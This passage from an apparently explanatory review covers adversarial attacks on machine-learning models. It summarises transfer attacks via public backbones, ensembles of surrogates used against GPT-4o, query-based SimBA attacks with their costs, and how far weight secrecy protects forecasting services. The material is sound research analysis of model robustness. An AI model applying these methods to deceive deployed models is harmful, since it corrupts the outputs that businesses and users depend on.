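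They also tested a simpler "backbone attack", which uses no surrogate classifier. It runs PGD on the public backbone to make the attacked image's features as different as possible from the original's. The attacker doesn't need to know the target's task, training data or added layers. This attack beat almost all the attacks that used surrogate classifiers and was nearly as effective as white-box PGD. In a separate test on one backbone, knowing its weights was at least as useful as knowing everything about the target's training except the weights.

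Arakelyan and colleagues also report that the backbone attack did much better than a strong query-based attack, but they allowed that attack only 10 queries per image. SimBA's median query count on ImageNet was in the hundreds, so this comparison is weak evidence about query-based attacks with realistic budgets. Their comparison with white-box PGD is more informative.

Retraining all of a model's weights, instead of only the added layers, made attacks from surrogate classifiers much less effective, but the backbone attack still worked well. In *From Pretrain to Pain*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in video models. They used only an open pretrained model to attack systems built from it across 24 tasks, without querying the systems or knowing their tasks.

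Attackers can also combine many surrogates. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, used up to 64 image classifiers at once to create images that a target model would mistake for a chosen class. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of surrogates, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. With a set of image encoders as surrogates, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI has not released.

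Averaging the surrogates' gradients worked poorly because the gradients cancelled out more as models were added, so Liu and colleagues had to use a method that favours directions the models have in common. If forecasters fail in different ways, they may have few such directions, and adding more surrogates might help less.

These transfer studies don't isolate the effect of the target's size. Liu and colleagues found that Phi-3-vision, the smallest of three open vision-language models, was the most robust, but the models also differ in design and training.

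### What hiding the weights protects

If a company keeps a model's weights secret, attackers must use queries to get information that they could otherwise compute easily by backpropagation. The company can charge for those queries, limit their number and look for suspicious patterns. Google's image-labelling service charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries when Guo and colleagues attacked it. Their method, SimBA, removed the service's top three labels from close to 70% of 50 test images within 5,000 queries, or at most $7.50 per image. At the same price, the 38,700 queries needed to estimate 300 gradients of a forecaster that takes 128 readings would cost about $58. That might deter someone who wants to disrupt thousands of routine forecasts, but not someone who could profit from changing a single forecast of electricity prices.

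Secrecy gives much less protection to a service built on a public model. Zhang and colleagues attacked officially released weights, which anyone can download. If a company runs one of these forecasters unchanged, an attacker who identifies it can run PGD on a private copy and send the service only the finished perturbation. The attacker could identify the model by sending the service a few series and comparing its forecasts with those of each public model. The backbone results suggest that fine-tuning a public model may not be enough to prevent such attacks, although no one has shown this for forecasters.

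How much a large model benefits from keeping its weights private depends on why the size effect vanished under SimBA. If SimBA was too weak to reveal the effect, an attacker who can make tens of thousands of queries may still be able to exploit the larger model's extra vulnerability. If gradient masking in the smaller models created the trend under PGD, the larger model had no extra vulnerability for secrecy to hide.
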